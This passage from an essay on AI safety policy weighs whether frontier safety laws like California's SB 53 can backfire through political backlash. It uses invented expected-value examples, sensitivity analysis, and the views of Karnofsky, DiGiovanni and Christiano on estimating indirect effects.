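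By that test, a licensing system that left a few AI companies in control of the market would deserve more suspicion than SB 53, which puts duties on the richest developers. But the test would have missed the danger in Busia's devaluation, because the people who rose against it were losing from it. A law that costs powerful companies money risks the same kind of backlash.

Even analysts who want to include political effects have little to measure. Researchers could study seat belt laws because many states passed them at different times and kept records of traffic deaths. Only three states have frontier safety laws, all three share one Congress and one president, and the catastrophes that legislators want to prevent have not happened.

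People also tend to notice the indirect effects that suit them. Hirschman treated the claim that a reform will backfire as a standard argument of its opponents, but reformers use it too. Newsom used it to justify vetoing SB 1047, and some of the bill's supporters then used it against the veto. An estimate has to include the effects that hurt a side's case as well as those that help it, and few people in the dispute have a reason to produce one.

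Some of the people who do have a reason to estimate indirect effects may lack the training. In a talk shortly before the 2024 election, Ngo argued that the AI safety movement had begun to influence governments without learning to think about politics on that scale. A failed start-up just goes out of business, but a bad law can do enormous harm. He thought the movement was good at imagining the distant future but poor at understanding the next 20 years of politics. Like Tabarrok, he took environmentalism as a warning, and he feared that badly designed AI rules could obstruct safety research.

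Ngo said that he was speaking well outside his expertise, and one of his examples shows how easily such analysis goes wrong. He attributed the American economy's faster growth over the previous two decades mainly to lighter regulation than in the European Union. A reader pointed out that between 2000 and 2022 the American economy grew by about 55% and the EU's by 35%, but the American population grew by 20% and the EU's by only 5%. With the EU's population growth, the American economy would have grown by 1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 − 1, or about 36%, almost the same as the EU's. Estimating indirect effects requires thinking about big political forces, but claims about those forces still need to be checked against the data.

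### A worked example

Suppose that a bill has a 30% chance of passing and would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by one unit. Proposing it also creates a 20% chance of a backlash that would increase the risk by one unit, whether or not the bill passes. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected total is

0.30 × 1 − 0.20 × 1 = +0.10

On average, then, proposing the bill makes the world safer. If the chance of a backlash is 35%, the total becomes 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, and the sponsors should drop the bill or change it. The total changes sign at 30%. An analyst who counts only direct effects gets +0.30 whatever the chance of a backlash.

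An analyst can find out which estimates matter most by changing one at a time and leaving the others as they were. The ranges below reflect how much is usually known. Sponsors can count likely votes, but they have very little evidence about how probable or how harmful a backlash would be.

| Estimate | Starting value | Plausible range | Total across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 30% | 20% to 40% | 0.00 to +0.20 |
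| Reduction in risk if it passes | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Chance of a backlash | 20% | 5% to 50% | +0.25 to −0.20 |
| Harm done by a backlash | 1 | 0.1 to 3 | +0.28 to −0.30 |

Official assessments leave out the two estimates about the backlash, which affect the total most. Most of the effort goes into estimating the direct effects, where better figures would change the total less.

To do the sum, people also have to say what they mean by a backlash. If the chance of one is 15% without the bill and 35% with it, the bill is responsible for only 20 percentage points, and the total goes back to +0.10. Much of the argument about Leading the Future is about the size of this difference.

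Whether a bill can backfire also depends on what the backlash damages. If the backlash only repeals the new law, the worst result is a return to the starting point. With a 35% chance of repeal, the bill would still be worth 0.30 × 0.65, or about +0.20. For the bill to backfire, the backlash must destroy something else, such as other states' laws or the chance of a better bill later.

Indirect effects can also change which bill is best, even if every bill still does more good than harm. Compare the first bill with a milder one that has a 50% chance of passing, reduces the risk by 0.4 and has only a 5% chance of causing the same backlash. Counting only direct effects, the first bill is better, with an expected risk reduction of 0.30 compared with 0.20 for the milder bill. Including the backlash lowers these figures to 0.10 and 0.15, so the milder bill is better. SB 53's sponsor faced a similar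 choice after SB 1047 was vetoed.

The same method gives a rough value for research. Suppose the chance of a backlash is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, which averages 20%. Sponsors who don't know which figure is right will propose the bill, with an expected value of +0.10. If they could find out, they would propose it at 5%, for +0.25, and not at 35%, for 0, which averages +0.125. Knowing the answer would therefore be worth 0.025 units, a quarter of the bill's expected value. Few polls or interviews would settle the question that fully, but a good study could easily be worth its cost.

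### Whether such sums mean anything

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and now works at Anthropic. His wife is one of Anthropic's founders, so he has a large financial stake in the company. In an 80,000 Hours interview released in October 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that any one AI project is slightly more likely than not to do more good than harm, but that the odds are worse than 51 to 49. If the possible good and harm are equally large, a project with odds of 51 to 49 has an expected benefit of only 2% of the possible good.

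One familiar reason he gave is that research can give false assurance. Another is that almost any policy concentrates or spreads out control of AI, and either change could be the wrong one. He added that an advocate can do serious harm just by annoying the wrong person.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60 to 40 was fairer for work such as alignment and security research over the next 20 to 50 years, though he thought most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky agreed that people can be more confident about narrower goals. His own figure was for the effect on the whole future, over billions of years, and allowed for the possibility that an AI takeover would turn out well. Whether a safety law backfires is a narrower question, since it depends only on the law's own goal. But Wiblin's odds were for technical work, and Karnofsky thought anything touching policy had close to a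 50% chance of doing harm, so 60 to 40 may be too optimistic for a bill.

Wiblin also found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky accepted that the odds would be better, because with many projects the good and bad luck partly cancel out. If 10,000 independent projects each had a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, together they would have about a 98% chance of doing good overall. But safety bills are not independent, because a federal override provoked by one state's law would cancel other states' laws too. Adding more bills would not reduce that risk by averaging.

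Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further and argues that any net figure would be arbitrary. His argument has three steps:

1. To prefer one action because it is better for everyone it affects, one needs some reason to expect that an ideal version of oneself, who could add up all the consequences, would prefer it too.
2. If one understands the consequences too roughly, one has no such reason. The two actions are then not equally good but impossible to compare.
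3. People do understand the consequences that roughly. Some important ones have not occurred to anybody, and the rest are too vague to value precisely.

He concludes that nobody can justify preferring any action on these grounds, although other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply. In the worked example, he would object to the 20% chance of a backlash because a range of other figures is just as defensible. Across the range in the table, the total runs from −0.20 to +0.25. He thinks taking the middle does not help, because giving every figure equal weight is also arbitrary.

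DiGiovanni thinks that new arguments often reverse earlier judgements, and he collects warnings of this kind in *Quotes*. In one, the writer Wei Dai argues that company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI model while they know it has a serious unsolved problem. Solving the problems they understand therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems they have not noticed. A law that made companies test for well-known dangers could have the same effect, but someone who had not thought of this argument would leave that effect out of their estimate.

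A common reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly. Another reply is that people's judgement is at least slightly better than chance, which is enough to act on. DiGiovanni says that nobody has shown this for effects on such a large scale, and that the examples people think of may be a biased sample.

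*AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a public question session, includes a more practical objection from a reader, Ben West. West thinks the best-known reversals in AI safety came from misjudging dangers that people already knew about. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea, and West remembers someone telling him in 2015 that Yudkowsky's institute was doing more harm than good for that reason. DiGiovanni replied that people understood only roughly how the danger would work, and so gave it too little weight.

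Schmied lists mostly familiar ways for legislation to backfire. If the main difficulty is judging these known dangers, better evidence will help. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare actions on a smaller scale, where they understand the causes well and have a record of success. Predicting whether Congress will override state AI laws within two years is much closer to that kind of problem than predicting the fate of the universe. But DiGiovanni doubts that even a theory of politics as good as twentieth-century economics would tell anyone how to improve the far future.

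Several years before this exchange, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made the opposite case. He thought that people who worry about side effects often hugely overestimate them, because changing the world a lot takes a lot of effort and rarely happens by accident. For somebody making a serious attempt to do good, he thought the more important risk was that the work would achieve nothing. He also listed ways his own research might do harm, for example by making irresponsible projects look respectable.

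Christiano made an exception for attempts to gain political influence or to defeat other people's plans, where he thought the numbers are often different. A campaign for a safety bill usually involves both. It also has opponents, such as Leading the Future, who work deliberately against it, whereas no one is trying to bring about accidental harms, so his argument is less reassuring for legislators than for researchers.

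### Better estimates

A calculation like the one in the worked example can make a claim of backfire specific enough to argue about, though it cannot show whether a bill will be good for humanity in the long run. With the starting figures for the bill's chances and benefits, a critic who says that proposing it would do more harm than good must think that the proposal adds more than 30 percentage points to the chance of a backlash, or that a backlash would do more harm than the bill would do good.

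Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a calculator that lets users include a chance of doing harm. One set of assumptions for a project to reduce the risk of extinction gives it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it does harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. With the benefit set at 1, the expected value is

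0.027 × (0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 0.30) ≈ 0.016

Without the chance of harm, the project's value would be about 0.019, so including that chance reduces the value by 13%. The harm would have to be more than twice as large as the benefit to cancel it. But nearly all the results were negative when the calculation gave extra weight to bad outcomes to reflect risk aversion. The decision therefore depends on both the odds and how cautious one wants to be.

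This is better than assuming that a project cannot do harm, but the 30% is just a number the user enters. The calculation does not model how the harm would come about, and a user assessing a safety bill would still have to estimate the political reaction separately.

Forecasters could supply some of those estimates. Before a governor decides on a bill, they could estimate the chance that Congress will override state AI laws within two years if the governor signs it, and the chance if the governor vetoes it. If their answers were 25% and 20%, the bill might not account for the whole five-point difference, because a governor may be more likely to sign when AI is already a prominent issue, and that prominence could itself make Congress act. One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that the governor decides by tossing a coin, so that they can't infer anything about the political climate from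 the decision.

After enough bills, anyone could check the forecasters' record. Of the bills they gave a 20% chance of a backlash, about a fifth should have had one. Precise figures are worth asking for, because the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that forecasts of international politics lose a good deal of information when analysts round them into broad categories. Forecasters would have a much weaker basis for estimating how much an override would raise the risk of a catastrophe, because nobody can score those estimates in time to learn from them.

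### Laws that allow for mistakes

Legislators can also write laws that do less damage if their estimates are wrong, for example by acting in stages and watching the reaction. The European Commission described its plan for AI, which accompanied the AI Act with changes to product safety and liability rules, as "staged, step-by-step". The weakness of this method is that each stage needs its own political support. In 2025, for example, the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on liability for AI. Opponents may also fight the first stage because they expect more to follow, as AI companies did with SB 53.

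A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits how long a mistake can last and gives them a reason to review the evidence. It also helps the law's opponents, who only have to block renewal, which is easier than passing a bill. A sunset clause in a safety law therefore favours the industry, while one in a law that overrides state rules favours the states. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act put a sunset clause on its override of state rules.

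Reversible steps are safer than permanent ones for the same reason, but a law can be easy to repeal even when its political effects are hard to reverse. Ghana's new rulers restored the old exchange rate at once, but that did not bring back Busia's government. If a safety bill leads an industry to build a permanent lobbying operation, withdrawing the bill will not shut that operation down.

Karnofsky objects to the idea that preserving options is a neutral choice in politics. Wiblin had suggested preparing policies that could either concentrate control of AI or spread it, so that governments could choose later depending on which danger looked worse. Karnofsky replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody knows who will be in power then, or whether they will share the goals of the people who gave them the option.

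An option can't be worth less than nothing to the person who holds it, since they can choose not to use it, but it can easily harm everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law lets the government stop a company from training a model. There is a 60% chance that officials use this power well, which cuts risk by one unit, and a 40% chance that they use it to help a favoured company, which adds two units. The expected reduction in risk is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 units, so the law raises expected risk even though it forces nobody to do anything.

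If Congress had created a licensing system for AI models in 2024, under Biden, Trump would have controlled it within months. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting narrow conditions for using a power and letting companies challenge decisions in court. But narrower conditions also leave the government less able to respond to unforeseen dangers, and responding to those is the main reason to keep options open.
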